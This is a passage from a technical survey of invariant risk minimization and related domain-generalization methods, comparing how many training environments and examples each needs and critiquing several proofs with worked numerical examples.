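When several predictors are invariant across all environments, the original IRM can also select one with a higher worst-case risk than another. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, X1 and X2 take the values −1, 0 and 1, and the mean of Y is 0.3·X1 given X1 and 0.3·X2 given X2 in every environment. X2 is 0 with probability 1/3 + 2θ, where θ varies between −1/6 and 1/3. The predictor 0.3·X1 has loss 0.47 in every environment, while 0.3·X2 has loss 0.47 + 0.09·θ. If θ is negative in all training environments, X2 is 0 less than a third of the time in them, which makes it more informative than X1, so IRM selects 0.3·X2. The loss of that predictor approaches 0.50 in unseen environments as θ approaches 1/3.

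The loss differs by at most 0.03, but the example shows that finding all the right invariances is not enough to minimise worst-case risk. The variance of Y given X2 depends on whether X2 is 0, which violates the constant-variance requirement in Ahuja and colleagues' invariance condition.

#### When two environments settle the matter

Kamath and colleagues also give a general condition under which invariance carries over to unseen environments. Suppose X and Y take finitely many values, and each probability is an analytic function of some parameters, such as a polynomial in β. Then, for almost every choice of two or more training environments, any predictor that is invariant across them in the original sense is invariant across the whole family.

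Finitely many inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways, so there are finitely many essentially different representations. For each one, the difference between the conditional means in two environments is an analytic function of the parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a negligible set, so the two means almost never coincide unless they are equal for all parameter values. When X is continuous, there are infinitely many representations to exclude, and the proof requires a set of training environments with positive measure. The same is true of the scalar constraint, even with finitely many inputs.

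Even when environments vary continuously, an invariance shared by all the training environments may not hold in unseen ones. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments that varies continuously with a parameter between 0 and 1 and shares an invariance for all values below 1/4 but not beyond. A learner could not detect this change even with infinitely many training environments below 1/4.

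### Comparing features given the label

Some methods need fewer environments because they assume more. IRM looks for features that predict the label in the same way in every environment. An alternative is to look for features whose distribution given the label is the same across environments.

In the running example, when Y = 1 the mean of X1 is 0.5 and the mean of X2 is a. The conditional means are (0.5, 1) in the first environment and (0.5, 2) in the second. They differ only in X2, so the learner discards X2 and regresses Y on X1. It obtains (1, 0) from two environments, one fewer than IRM requires.

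*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into an algorithm, ISR-Mean, for the classification model of Rosenfeld and colleagues. ISR-Mean computes the mean of X among positive examples in each environment. These means differ only along the spurious directions, so the directions in which they do not vary carry only invariant features. Principal component analysis finds those directions, and ERM then fits a classifier to the data projected onto them. ISR-Mean succeeds with d_s + 1 environments if no mean is a weighted combination of the others with weights that add up to 1. It also avoids IRM's difficult optimisation, because both steps can be solved efficiently to the global optimum.

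*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to regression, again with d_s + 1 environments, and to classification with k classes. In classification, each class supplies its own set of means, so about d_s/k + 1 environments are enough. With 90 spurious dimensions and 10 classes, that is 10 environments.

ISR-Cov, a second algorithm from Wang, Si and colleagues, uses covariances and needs only two environments. In the classification model, the covariance of X given the label is a fixed part from the invariant features plus σ_e² times a fixed part from the spurious ones. If σ_e² differs between the two environments, subtracting one covariance from the other cancels the invariant part and reveals every spurious direction at once. This would reveal nothing in the running example, because the covariance of X1 and X2 given Y does not depend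 on a. The number of environments a method needs therefore depends on which aspect of the distribution changes.

#### Removing spurious dimensions in rounds

Chen and colleagues consider a less regular model, in which the spurious features have an arbitrary covariance in each environment plus random noise. Their algorithm, iterative feature matching, divides the training environments into small groups and uses one group per round. Each round keeps only the largest set of directions whose second moments given the label agree across that group. The invariant directions always meet this condition, but a set with many spurious directions is unlikely to, so each round removes at least about half of the remaining spurious directions.

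Each round uses a new group because a projection that hides the differences within one group is unlikely to hide them in the next. About log₂(d_s) rounds are enough, which is seven for 90 spurious dimensions. The number of environments per round grows logarithmically with the dimensions and the size of the covariances, but the theorem does not specify the constants.

The extra randomness does not help IRM. Chen and colleagues prove that with E ≤ d_s environments and linearly independent spurious means, some combination of spurious features still has the same best coefficient in every environment. ERM can also fail. In the cases they construct, any linear classifier above a certain training accuracy errs at least half the time when the spurious means change sign. This accuracy threshold can be barely better than guessing. They mention that a simpler algorithm needs only a constant number of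 environments in their model, but they call the algorithm extremely brittle because it depends so heavily on that model.

#### The cost of the stronger assumption

All these methods assume that the invariant features have the same distribution given the label in every environment, but the invariance condition allows that distribution to change. Suppose the variance of X1 in the running example is 1 at a = 1 but 3 at a = 2, perhaps because the second hospital sees a wider range of patients. The rule Y = X1 + ε has not changed, but the means given Y = 1 are now (0.5, 1) and (0.75, 2). These means agree only along the direction X1 − 0.25·X2, so the method keeps a combination that includes the spurious feature X2.

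Arjovsky and colleagues make a related argument for discrete inputs X whose frequencies vary between environments while the label follows a fixed rule with random flips. For almost all choices of frequencies, requiring the features to have the same distribution given the label in every environment rules out every useful representation, including X itself.

| Method | Environments for 10 invariant and 90 spurious dimensions | What must hold |
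|---|---|---|
| IRM, theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues | 101 | General position, and a representation of rank 10 |
| IRM, theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues | 91 as stated, 92 as corrected | Normal features given the label |
| ISR-Mean | 91 | The same, with spurious means that vary in every direction |
| ISR for 10 classes | 10 | A separate set of means for each class |
| Iterative feature matching | Of order log(90), up to further logarithmic factors | Random variation in the spurious covariances |
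| ISR-Cov | 2 | The same normal model, with different spurious variances |

### Searching over subsets of features

If the learner observes the causal features separately, it can restrict Φ to subsets of them. Two environments are then enough in the running example, because X1 alone is the only nonempty subset whose best weights are the same in both. The restriction rules out the false solution, which requires a particular mixture of X1 and X2.

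*Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (Fan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) builds this idea into a single objective. The objective is the pooled squared error plus a penalty that measures, for each feature with a nonzero weight, how strongly the prediction error correlates with that feature in each environment. For the false solution (−0.5, 0.5), the average product of the error and X1 is 1 at a = 1 and 0.5 at a = 2, and the averages for X2 are the same. IRM's constraint adds these averages with weights −0.5 and 0.5, so they cancel. The new penalty squares each average before adding them, which prevents the cancellation. The predictor (1, 0) has no penalty because its error, ε, is uncorrelated with X1, and the penalty ignores X2, whose weight is zero.

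Their method can succeed with two environments if, roughly, every set of features that would mislead pooled regression has different best weights in one environment than in the other. This condition does not depend on the number of spurious dimensions. But the method does not apply to scrambled inputs such as pixels, where no subset of the observed features contains only causal information.

The other obstacle is the search over feature subsets. With 100 features there are about 10³⁰ subsets, and each added feature doubles the number. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu et al., 2025) proves that even deciding whether two environments share a nontrivial invariant linear predictor on some subset of the features is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm works in general unless P = NP. Unlimited data would not remove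 this difficulty. Efficient algorithms need further assumptions about how the environments differ. ISR-Mean makes such an assumption, which lets it replace the search with a principal component analysis.

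## Linear predictors: what finite data guarantee

With finite data, a learner cannot check whether a predictor satisfies the IRM constraint exactly, because even the invariant predictor will usually have a small nonzero gradient in a sample. Ahuja and colleagues therefore relax the constraint. Let g_e(f) be the derivative that IRMv1 penalises, which is the rate at which the risk in environment e changes as one scales up the output of f. Let π_e be the share of training examples that come from e. The average squared gradient is

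G(f) = Σ_e π_e·g_e(f)²

Relaxed IRM picks the predictor with the lowest average training risk among those with G(f) ≤ ε. (In this section ε is a tolerance, not the noise variable of the running example.) The result depends heavily on ε. In the running example, ERM's predictor (0.4, 0.4) has gradients of −0.48 and 0.48, so G = 0.2304, and relaxed IRM with ε = 0.25 returns that same predictor.

### Estimating the squared gradient from pairs

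The obvious estimate of g_e(f)², the square of the average derivative in the sample, is too high on average because sampling error adds to it. It is also awkward to analyse because Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound on how much a sample average differs from its expectation, does not apply directly to the square of an average.

Ahuja and colleagues use the fact that if D and D′ are independent draws of the same random variable, then E[D·D′] = E[D]². They split the examples from each environment into pairs, compute the derivative for each example, and multiply the two derivatives in each pair. The average of these products is an unbiased estimate of G.

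For squared error, the derivative for one example is 2·f(x)·(f(x) − y). If f predicts 1 for an example with label 2, and 0.5 for an example with label 0, the derivatives are −2 and 0.5, and their product is −1. A single product can therefore be negative even though G cannot, and only the average of the products comes close to G.

If no derivative is larger than L′ in size, every product lies between −L′² and L′². A data set with |D| examples contains |D|/2 pairs. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate for one predictor is off by more than ε/2 with probability at most

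2·exp( −|D|·ε² / (16·L′⁴) )

For a class of N predictors, the probability that any estimate is off by that much is at most N times as large. Setting this equal to a permitted failure probability δ gives

|D| = (16·L′⁴/ε²)·log(2N/δ)

### Four results on sample size

The table gives the number of examples that Propositions 2 to 5 require. L is the largest possible loss, ν is the permitted excess in average training risk, and m is the mean of Y given X.

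| Proposition | Examples needed | Guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ |
|---|---|---|
| 2, IRM | max( 16·L′⁴/κ², 8·L²/ν² )·log(4N/δ) | Risk within ν of the best predictor with G ≤ ε |
| 3, ERM | (8·L²/ν²)·log(2N/δ) | Risk within ν of the best predictor in the class |
| 4, IRM under covariate shift | max( (8·L²/ν²)·log(4N/δ), (16·L′⁴/ε²)·log(4/δ) ) | Risk within ν of m |
| 5, IRM in a linear model | (16·L′⁴/ε²)·log(2N/δ) | Squared distance at most ε from the invariant predictor |

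Proposition 3 is a textbook result. Proposition 2 is its counterpart for IRM and makes no assumption about how the environments differ. It introduces κ, the smallest gap between ε and the value of G for any predictor in the class. The bound depends on κ because the proof requires the sample to place every predictor on the correct side of the threshold ε. Suppose the class contains a predictor with G = 0.2304 and the learner sets ε = 0.23. Then κ is at most 0.0004, and with L′ = 1, N = 10⁶ and δ = 0.05 the bound is at least 1.8 billion examples. If some predictor lies exactly on the threshold, the proposition gives no guarantee.

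Under covariate shift this difficulty disappears. The predictor m has zero gradient in every environment, so the learner needs a good enough estimate of G only for m, to avoid excluding it. That is why N does not appear in the second term of Proposition 4. The rest of the argument is the same as for ERM. With L = L′ = 1, ν = ε = 0.1, N = 10⁶ and δ = 0.05, the bounds are about 14,000 examples for ERM and 14,600 for IRM. If no two predictors in the class have training risks within ν of each other, both methods return m exactly. Both results require the class to contain m, and Proposition 4 also requires every environment to cover the same range of inputs.

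With confounded or anti-causal features, the two methods approach different predictors. In the running example ERM approaches (0.4, 0.4), whose squared distance from the invariant predictor (1, 0) is 0.52, and more data from the same environments will not reduce it. Proposition 5 concerns the linear model with scrambled features from Arjovsky's theorem. It states that relaxed IRM, run with tolerance ε/2, returns a predictor within squared distance ε of the invariant one. For L′ = 1, ε = 0.1, N = 10⁶ and δ = 0.05, it requires

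(16/0.01)·log(4·10⁷) ≈ 28,000 examples

This number rests on two optimistic assumptions. The first is a class of only 10⁶ predictors, which with ten features allows about four values for each weight. For infinite classes, Ahuja and colleagues replace N with a covering number, whose logarithm grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. The second is the low value L′ = 1. If predictions and labels lie between −1 and 1, the derivative can be as large as 4, which raises the requirement 256-fold to about 7.2 million.

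Ahuja and colleagues also ran regressions on simulated data with ten features and two training environments. After 2,000 examples, the average squared distance from the invariant predictor was as follows:

| Type of shift | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Confounded features | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Anti-causal features | 0.77 | 0.54 |

IRM's advantage with anti-causal features fits the theory, but its error fell only from 0.61 to 0.54 after the first 500 examples. The simulation used two environments, far fewer than the 20 that general position requires for ten features, so it does not test Proposition 5 under Proposition 5's assumptions.

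### The assumptions behind Proposition 5

Besides the linear model itself, the proposition assumes the following:

- The noise and all features have a fixed maximum size.
- Every environment supplies at least some minimum share of the data.
- The class is a finite set of linear predictors that includes the invariant one, and the squared length of every weight vector in it lies between ω and Ω, with ω > 0.
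- The training environments satisfy a numerical version of general position.

The last condition uses the same vectors as general position, q_e(x) = Σ_e·x − c_e, where c_e is the mean of the product of X and the noise in Y. For every vector x with squared length at least ε, the sum of the matrices q_e(x)·q_e(x)ᵀ over the training environments must have a smallest eigenvalue of at least 1/(4·π_min), where π_min describes the minimum share of data.

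The proof shows, without using the training risk, that any predictor in the class with G ≤ ε must be close to the invariant one. The lower limit ω is necessary because the predictor that always outputs 0 has zero gradient in every environment.

An earlier version of the paper contained an error in this proof, which Advait Parulekar and Sanjay Shakkottai found. The current version corrects it and keeps the main findings, but several constants still differ between the main text and the supplement:

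- The main text requires π_e ≥ π_min/|E_tr|, where |E_tr| is the number of training environments, while the proof uses π_e ≥ π_min. With 100 equally common environments, π_min can be 1 under the first definition but only 0.01 under the second, which makes the eigenvalue condition 100 times stricter.
- The proof uses an eigenvalue of at least 1/(4·π_min·ω). With the main text's 1/(4·π_min), the argument works only if ε is no larger than ω.
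- The supplement's formula for L′ omits a factor of 2 from the derivative. Restoring it multiplies the required sample size by 16.
- Proposition 4 has log(2/δ) in its statement and log(4/δ) in its proof. The table above uses the second.

None of these changes how the bound depends on ε, N or δ. A more serious problem is that the eigenvalue condition fails for small ε even in very easy cases. For example, suppose there is a single causal feature with variance 1 in every environment, so that q_e(x) = x, and the environments are equally common. With the proof's constants, the condition becomes x² ≥ 1/(4ω) whenever x² ≥ ε. If ω = 1, this fails for every ε below 0.25, so the proposition never guarantees a squared distance below 0.25, however much data the learner has. A weaker condition, that the eigenvalue is at least ε/(4·π_min·ω), leads to the same contradiction in the proof and holds for every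 ε in this example.

### From parameter error to risk

A small distance between weight vectors does not by itself mean a small difference in risk. Let v* be the invariant predictor's weights, and let the learner return v* + u. Its error on one example is the noise in Y minus u·X. Squaring and averaging gives the excess risk over the invariant predictor:

R_e(v* + u) − R_e(v*) = uᵀΣ_e·u − 2·uᵀc_e

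Both Σ_e and c_e depend on the environment. In the running example, u = (0, 0.1) gives an excess risk of 0.01·(2a² + 1) − 0.2·a.

| a | Risk of (1, 0) | Risk of (1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.23 |
| −10 | 1 | 5.01 |
| −100 | 1 | 221 |

The squared distance between the two predictors is only 0.01, but the worst-case risk of (1, 0.1) is infinite if a can be any real number. A guarantee that the parameters are approximately correct therefore bounds worst-case risk only over families with bounded moments. The exception is a method that sets the weight on X2 to exactly zero, as a search over subsets of features can. Proposition 5 also gives the invariant predictor exactly if the finite class contains no other predictor within squared distance ε.

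For a bounded family, let s be the largest eigenvalue of Σ_e in any environment, and σ² the variance of the noise in Y. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, −2·uᵀc_e is at most 2σ·√(uᵀΣ_e·u). If the squared length of u is at most ε, then in every environment

R_e(v* + u) ≤ ( σ + √(s·ε) )²

Suppose a lies between −2 and 2 in the running example, so that s is about 9.5. For ε = 0.1 the bound is 3.9, which is higher than the risk of 2 from always predicting 0. The bound is not especially loose, since the predictor (0.9, 0.3) is within squared distance 0.1 of (1, 0) and has a risk of 3.14 at a = −2.

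Small errors matter because the excess risk contains a term proportional to the length of u. In ordinary regression c_e is zero, so the excess risk shrinks with the square of that length. Here, halving the excess risk means reducing ε about fourfold, which takes 16 times as much data according to Proposition 5. To bring the bound in this example down to 1.1, ε must be about 0.00025. Even with L′ = 1, the formula then gives about 4.4 billion examples. This number is an upper bound on what IRM needs, and the true requirement may be much lower, but the proposition doesn't show that it is.

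### Approximate invariance in most environments

A weaker guarantee can avoid the general position assumption. *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations* (Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai, 2022) assumes that the training environments and the new one are random draws from the same distribution, and allows failure in a small share δ′ of new environments. It considers linear causal models with n features, in which interventions can change anything except how Y depends on its causes.

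They call a representation approximately invariant in an environment if the gradient of the risk with respect to a fixed final layer has length at most ε there. With of order

( n⁴ + log(1/δ) ) / δ′

training environments, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ: in all but a share δ′ of new environments, every representation that is approximately invariant throughout training remains so.

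The argument treats environments as examples in ordinary learning, much as Dwork and colleagues do. With the final layer fixed, each representation either passes or fails the gradient test in a given environment. The gradient is linear in the roughly n² second moments of the data, so its squared length is quadratic in them, with on the order of n⁴ terms. The test is therefore a linear threshold rule in about n⁴ dimensions, which limits its VC dimension.

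For ten features and δ′ = 0.05, n⁴/δ′ is 200,000 environments before constants, compared with 20 under general position. If interventions only set some of k known features to chosen values, n⁴ drops to k⁴, which is 81 for three features. With finite data, the learner also needs on the order of n³/ε² examples from each environment, up to logarithmic factors, and the gradient limit in new environments doubles to 2ε.

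Parulekar and colleagues use an example to show why they do not guarantee invariance in every environment. Suppose X1 is always 1, and each later feature in a chain copies the one before it unless an intervention sets it to 0, which happens with probability 1/2. Y depends on the last feature. X1 has the same relation to Y in every environment with at least one intervention. The relation changes only when there are no interventions, which has probability 1/2^(n−1) for n features. With 21 features, that is about one environment in a million, so a learner would need on the order of a million environments to see one. Their guarantee permits failure in such a rare environment, which the min-max objective does not allow.

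Their guarantee also covers gradients, not risk. A representation that discards every feature has zero gradient in every environment but predicts nothing. In a simulation with seven variables and 3 to 20 training environments, most subsets of features that looked invariant in training remained invariant in most of 100 test environments, while the least-squares weights on all features almost never did.

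### Anchor regression and bounded shifts

If only families with bounded moments allow a useful guarantee, one can build the bound into the objective. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, do this for environments that differ by shifts, meaning that something outside the system adds a constant to some variables and the effect spreads to others. The anchor A is a variable that records where the data come from, such as a hospital code. For a predictor with weights b, the method minimises

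E[ (error − mean error given A)² ] + γ·E[ (mean error given A)² ]

The first term measures how much the errors vary within hospitals, and the second measures how far each hospital's average error is from zero. With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares, and a larger γ puts more weight on differences between hospitals.

Their Theorem 1 states that this expression equals the largest risk over a family of shifts in the directions that A produces in training, with squared sizes up to γ times those in training. This holds because, in a linear system, a shift t adds a term k·t to the error, where k depends on b. The shift raises the risk by (k·t)², and the largest such increase within the family is γ times the second term. If the anchor also affects Y itself or a hidden cause of Y, the learner cannot identify the causal weights, but the formula for the worst-case risk still holds.

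In one of their examples, A is −1 or 1 with equal probability, H is a hidden cause, and

X = A + H + noise
Y = X + 2H + noise

where H and both noise terms are standard normal. In a new environment a fixed shift t replaces A. For a predictor b·X, the risk is (1 − b)²·(t² + 1) + (3 − b)² + 1, and anchor regression returns b = (γ + 4)/(γ + 2).

| Method | b | Risk at t = 0 | Risk at t = 1.8 | Risk at t = √5 | Risk at t = 5 |
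|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, γ = 1 | 1.67 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 5.4 | 14.3 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| Causal weight, γ → ∞ | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With γ = 5, anchor regression has the lowest worst-case risk over all shifts up to √5, or about 2.24. The causal weight is better only for shifts above about 3.5. In another example, Rothenhäusler and colleagues shift the hidden cause H instead of X, and the causal weight does worse than least squares at every shift they plot.

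The estimator is easy to compute. One multiplies each hospital's average X and Y by √γ, leaves the deviations from those averages unchanged, and runs least squares on the result. Rothenhäusler and colleagues also derive a finite-sample bound on the excess worst-case risk when the anchor takes a limited number of values. The bound covers problems with more features than observations.

The remaining choice is γ. If all variables are normal, minimising the objective also minimises a quantile of the risk across values of A, and γ = 3.84 corresponds to the 95% quantile. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) suggests leaving out one environment at a time and choosing the γ that performs best in the worst left-out environment. This protects against shifts about as large as those between the training environments. Choosing a larger γ requires knowledge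 of the application.

Anchor regression protects against changes in averages, so it does not help in the running example, where changing a alters the strength of a relationship. X and Y have mean zero for every a, so the average error is zero in every environment and the second term vanishes. The method therefore returns ERM's solution, (0.4, 0.4), for every γ above zero.

### Shifts in directions absent from training

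Theorem 1 covers only directions in which the training environments differ. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, ask what any method can achieve when a new environment also shifts features in other directions. In their linear model, X = A + η and Y = β*·X + ξ. The shift A varies between environments, while η and ξ may be correlated because of hidden causes. Training data determine β* only along directions in which A has varied. In the other directions many values of β* fit the data equally well, and each one implies a different worst-case risk. The worst-case risk is therefore only partially identified, and Kostin and colleagues judge a predictor by the largest of these risks.

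Suppose that X is a scanner reading and that all the training hospitals calibrate their scanners identically. The reading has variance 1, the least-squares weight for predicting Y is 0.6, and the remaining error has variance 1. A new hospital's calibration adds an offset with mean square γ′. If the learner knows only that β* lies between −1 and 1, the worst-case risk of a predictor b·X is

γ′·(1 + |b|)² + (b − 0.6)² + 1

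The first term is the largest possible effect of the offset, and the rest is the risk without it.

| γ′ | Best b | Lowest worst-case risk | Worst-case risk of least squares, b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 1.43 | 1.51 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.36 | 3.56 |
| 10 | 0 | 11.36 | 26.6 |

Once γ′ reaches 0.6, the best choice is to ignore the reading. Theorem 3.1 of Kostin and colleagues shows more generally that, for large enough shifts in new directions, the best predictor puts no weight on those directions, and even its worst-case risk grows in proportion to γ′. This holds even with unlimited data from the training environments, so only different environments or a tighter limit on β* can lower this risk. The worst-case risks of anchor regression and least squares also grow in proportion to γ′, but usually faster. In the scanner example, these two methods give the same predictor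 because the training data contain no shifts for anchor regression to use.

With unlabelled inputs from a known target, the learner can estimate γ′ instead of assuming a cautious bound on it, but β* in the new direction remains unknown.

*Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026) does not overcome this limit. It bounds the average risk over target domains, not the worst-case risk, and the bound includes a distance between source and target distributions that more data cannot reduce. The bound's sampling-error term is also unproven, because the proof rescales the error on only one side of an inequality.

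Kostin and colleagues tested their method on gene activity in single cells. They predicted each of 28 genes from the three genes most correlated with it, training on unmodified cells and cells with one of those three suppressed. Anchor regression and a related method did best when the test cells had the same gene suppressed, but they did worse than ordinary least squares when some test cells had a different gene suppressed. In the second case, the predictor that allows for unseen directions did better than all three, and its lead grew with the share of cells that had a different gene suppressed. Each task had only three features, but the result shows that protecting against the shifts seen in training can increase the error under other shifts.

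## Polynomial predictors

Ahuja and colleagues extend their sample bound for linear models to labels that depend on the causal features through a polynomial, such as when a drug's effect rises with the dose and then falls. They treat products of features as new features, which makes the polynomial linear in the new features.

### Lifting the linear model

The model is

Y = γ·ζ_p(Z1) + noise
X = S(Z1, Z2)

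As in the linear case, the matrix S mixes the causal features Z1 with the other features Z2. The new part is the map ζ_p, which lists all products of up to p entries of a vector. The Kronecker product W⊗W contains every product of two entries of W, and ζ_p(W) consists of W, W⊗W and so on, up to the product with p factors. With two features and p = 2,

ζ_2(X) = (X1, X2, X1², X1·X2, X2·X1, X2²)

The learner sees X and not Z = (Z1, Z2), so the reduction works only if ζ_p(X) is a linear function of ζ_p(Z). This follows from the mixed-product rule,

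(A⊗B)(C⊗D) = (AC)⊗(BD)

Setting A = B = S and C = D = Z gives (S⊗S)(Z⊗Z) = (SZ)⊗(SZ) = X⊗X, and the same argument works for longer products. Therefore ζ_p(X) = S̄·ζ_p(Z), where S̄ is block-diagonal with blocks S, S⊗S and so on. The same construction turns S̃, the matrix that recovers Z1 from X, into a block-diagonal matrix that recovers ζ_p(Z1) from ζ_p(X). The label is then a linear function of ζ_p(X) plus noise, as in the linear model.

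For example, let X1 = Z1 + Z2, X2 = Z2 and Y = Z1² + noise. Since Z1 = X1 − X2, the invariant predictor is

Z1² = X1² − X1·X2 − X2·X1 + X2²

so its weights on the six lifted features are (0, 0, 1, −1, −1, 1).

Proposition 6 (stated in full as Proposition 13 in the supplement) applies the linear result to these features. It keeps the assumptions of Proposition 5, including the finite set of weight vectors and the eigenvalue condition, but replaces X with ζ_p(X). Relaxed IRM then returns weights within squared distance ε of the invariant ones, and the sample-size formula is the same.

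This formula can give a much larger required sample size than in the linear case, because it contains the fourth power of L′, the largest possible derivative. If ten features lie between −1 and 1, the squared length of X is at most 10, while that of ζ_2(X) can reach 10 + 100 = 110. With the same limits on the weights, the supplement's bound on L′ can grow 11-fold, which raises the required sample size about 14,600-fold. This increase disappears if the predictions and labels stay within a fixed range for some other reason.

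### Counting environments

With n features, general position for a representation of rank 1 requires more than 2n − 1 environments, so at least 2n. Lifting replaces n with n + n² + … + nᵖ, and Ahuja and colleagues accordingly state that the number of environments must grow in the order of nᵖ. Many of the lifted features are copies of each other, such as X1·X2 and X2·X1. For ten original features, the counts are:

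| Degree p | Kronecker features | Environments needed | Distinct monomials | Environments needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 110 | 220 | 65 | 130 |
| 3 | 1,110 | 2,220 | 285 | 570 |

For a fixed degree p, removing the copies divides the count by roughly p! when n is large, so the count remains of order nᵖ. For a 784-pixel image, the size of an MNIST digit, degree 2 gives 308,504 distinct monomials, so the proposition requires 617,008 environments. A learner might succeed with far fewer, but the proposition would not guarantee it.

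### Repeated monomials

The copies also make the eigenvalue condition impossible to satisfy. Ahuja and colleagues do not address this problem in their derivation, but it is easy to check by hand. Let v be the vector with 1 in the position of X1·X2, −1 in the position of X2·X1 and 0 elsewhere. Then v·ζ_2(X) = 0 for every input in every environment, so Σ̄_e·v = 0 and the lifted second-moment matrix Σ̄_e is singular.

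The eigenvalue condition concerns the vectors

q_e(x) = Σ̄_e·x − c̄_e

where c̄_e is the mean of the lifted features multiplied by the noise. For every x, the product v·q_e(x) is zero, because both Σ̄_e·v and v·c̄_e are zero. All these vectors are orthogonal to v, so the matrix built from them has an eigenvalue of zero, while the condition requires a positive lower limit. As written, the condition fails whenever n and p are both at least 2, however many environments there are.

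The proposition would still fail if we ignored the condition. In the example above, adding v to the invariant weights gives (0, 0, 1, 0, −2, 1). This vector makes the same predictions as the invariant weights, but its squared distance from them is 2. If the learner's set contains both vectors, the learner cannot tell from any amount of data which one is intended.

Keeping one copy of each monomial removes the obstacle. The distinct monomials of X are still linear functions of those of Z, and the invariant predictor in the example becomes X1² − 2·X1·X2 + X2², with unique weights. Other duplicates can remain in some datasets, such as images whose pixels are all 0 or 1, where each pixel equals its own square.

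Removing the copies is not enough to establish general position. The measure-zero result of Arjovsky and colleagues applies to matrices whose entries can vary freely, but some entries of a lifted matrix must be equal. For example, the entry that pairs X1² with X2² and the entry that pairs X1·X2 with itself are both the mean of X1²·X2². Using the result for polynomials therefore requires a new argument that typical environments are different enough.

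### Errors outside the training range

Even a very accurate estimate of the weights can give poor predictions for large inputs. Suppose the learner's only error is 0.01 in one coefficient, so the squared distance from the invariant weights is 0.0001. At x = 10, this changes the prediction by 0.1 if the coefficient is on the linear term and by 10 if it is on the cubic term. The third column of the table shows how much the error adds to the risk in an environment where x is independent of the noise and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10.

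| Term | Shift at x = 10 | Added risk | Largest error at x = 10 if the error is at most 0.01 between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Quadratic | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Cubic | 10 | 1,500 | 40 |

The last column is based on small prediction errors instead of small coefficient errors. It uses the classical result that, among polynomials of the same degree and the same maximum size between −1 and 1, Chebyshev polynomials grow fastest outside that interval. A cubic predictor that is accurate to 0.01 throughout the training range can therefore be off by about 40 at x = 10.

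In the linear case, converting weights to worst-case risk depended on the second moments of X. For a polynomial of degree p, it depends on moments up to order 2p, so a guarantee for cubic predictors needs a bound on the sixth moments in every environment of the family.

### Nonlinear mixing

The label rule in Proposition 6 is polynomial, but the mixing of Z1 and Z2 into X is still linear. Ahuja and colleagues leave nonlinear mixing to future work. Their method extends to one special case, because the identification argument requires only that the invariant predictor be linear in the lifted features. If X1 = Z1 + Z2² and X2 = Z2, then Z1 = X1 − X2², so Z1² is a degree-4 polynomial in X. Two features give 14 monomials up to degree 4, so general position requires 28 environments, compared with 10 for degree 2. But if the learner sees X = Z1³ and the label depends on Z1, the invariant predictor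 is a cube root, which is not a polynomial.

Rosenfeld and colleagues study the general case, using the classification model from their linear theorem. The input is now x = f(z_c, z_e), where f can be any function that never maps two different pairs to the same x. Their Theorem 6.1 describes a predictor that almost satisfies the IRM constraint in training but behaves like ERM in distant environments.

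This predictor uses a ball around the mean of the spurious features for each label in each training environment. The balls are large enough to contain nearly all the training inputs. The representation returns only the invariant features for inputs inside the balls, but returns all the features for inputs outside them, where the final layer applies ERM's weights.

With 100 spurious dimensions of variance 1, at most about 4 in a million training inputs fall outside balls of radius 14.1. In a data set of 60,000 images, there is roughly an 80% chance or better that none does, and then this predictor and the invariant one give identical outputs on all the training data. With unlimited data, the two differ slightly. If a share s of the inputs lies outside the balls, the gradient penalty is of order s², while using the spurious features there typically lowers the risk by order s. This predictor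 can therefore achieve a lower value of the IRMv1 objective than the invariant one unless the penalty weight is very large.

Suppose there are ten training environments, and a new environment has spurious means at least 20 units from the centre of every ball (a typical input lies 10 units from its own mean). By the argument in their proof, fewer than one in ten million of the new inputs fall inside a ball, so the predictor almost always uses ERM's rule. If the correlations between the spurious features and the label are also reversed strongly enough, the predictor is wrong on about 97.5% of inputs or more.

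For the predictor to do badly, the new environment has to be both reversed and distant. An environment that exactly reverses one training environment has its means at the centres of existing balls, with the labels exchanged, so the predictor would use only the invariant features and do well.

Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ERM in this setting, and they extend the result to several related objectives. The theorem proves that a bad predictor exists, but not that training a neural network would find it. The construction also needs a very flexible class of predictors, because the predictor must ignore the spurious features throughout a ball and use them outside it. No polynomial in the hidden features can do this. A polynomial that is zero on a ball is zero everywhere, so one that ignores the spurious features throughout a ball must ignore them everywhere.

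### When training data determine the rest of the function

Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) express this difference between rigid and flexible classes as a general condition in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*. In their model, Y = f(X) + noise, where hidden causes may affect both X and the noise. New environments arise from interventions on X, which can move X outside its training range.

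They prove that the training distribution determines a predictor with nearly the lowest possible worst-case risk under two assumptions about f:

- The training distribution determines f at every input in the training range.
- Any two functions in the class that agree on the training range agree everywhere.

Also, either at least one intervention must make X independent of the hidden causes, or all of them must preserve how the hidden causes affect X, as adding a constant to X does.

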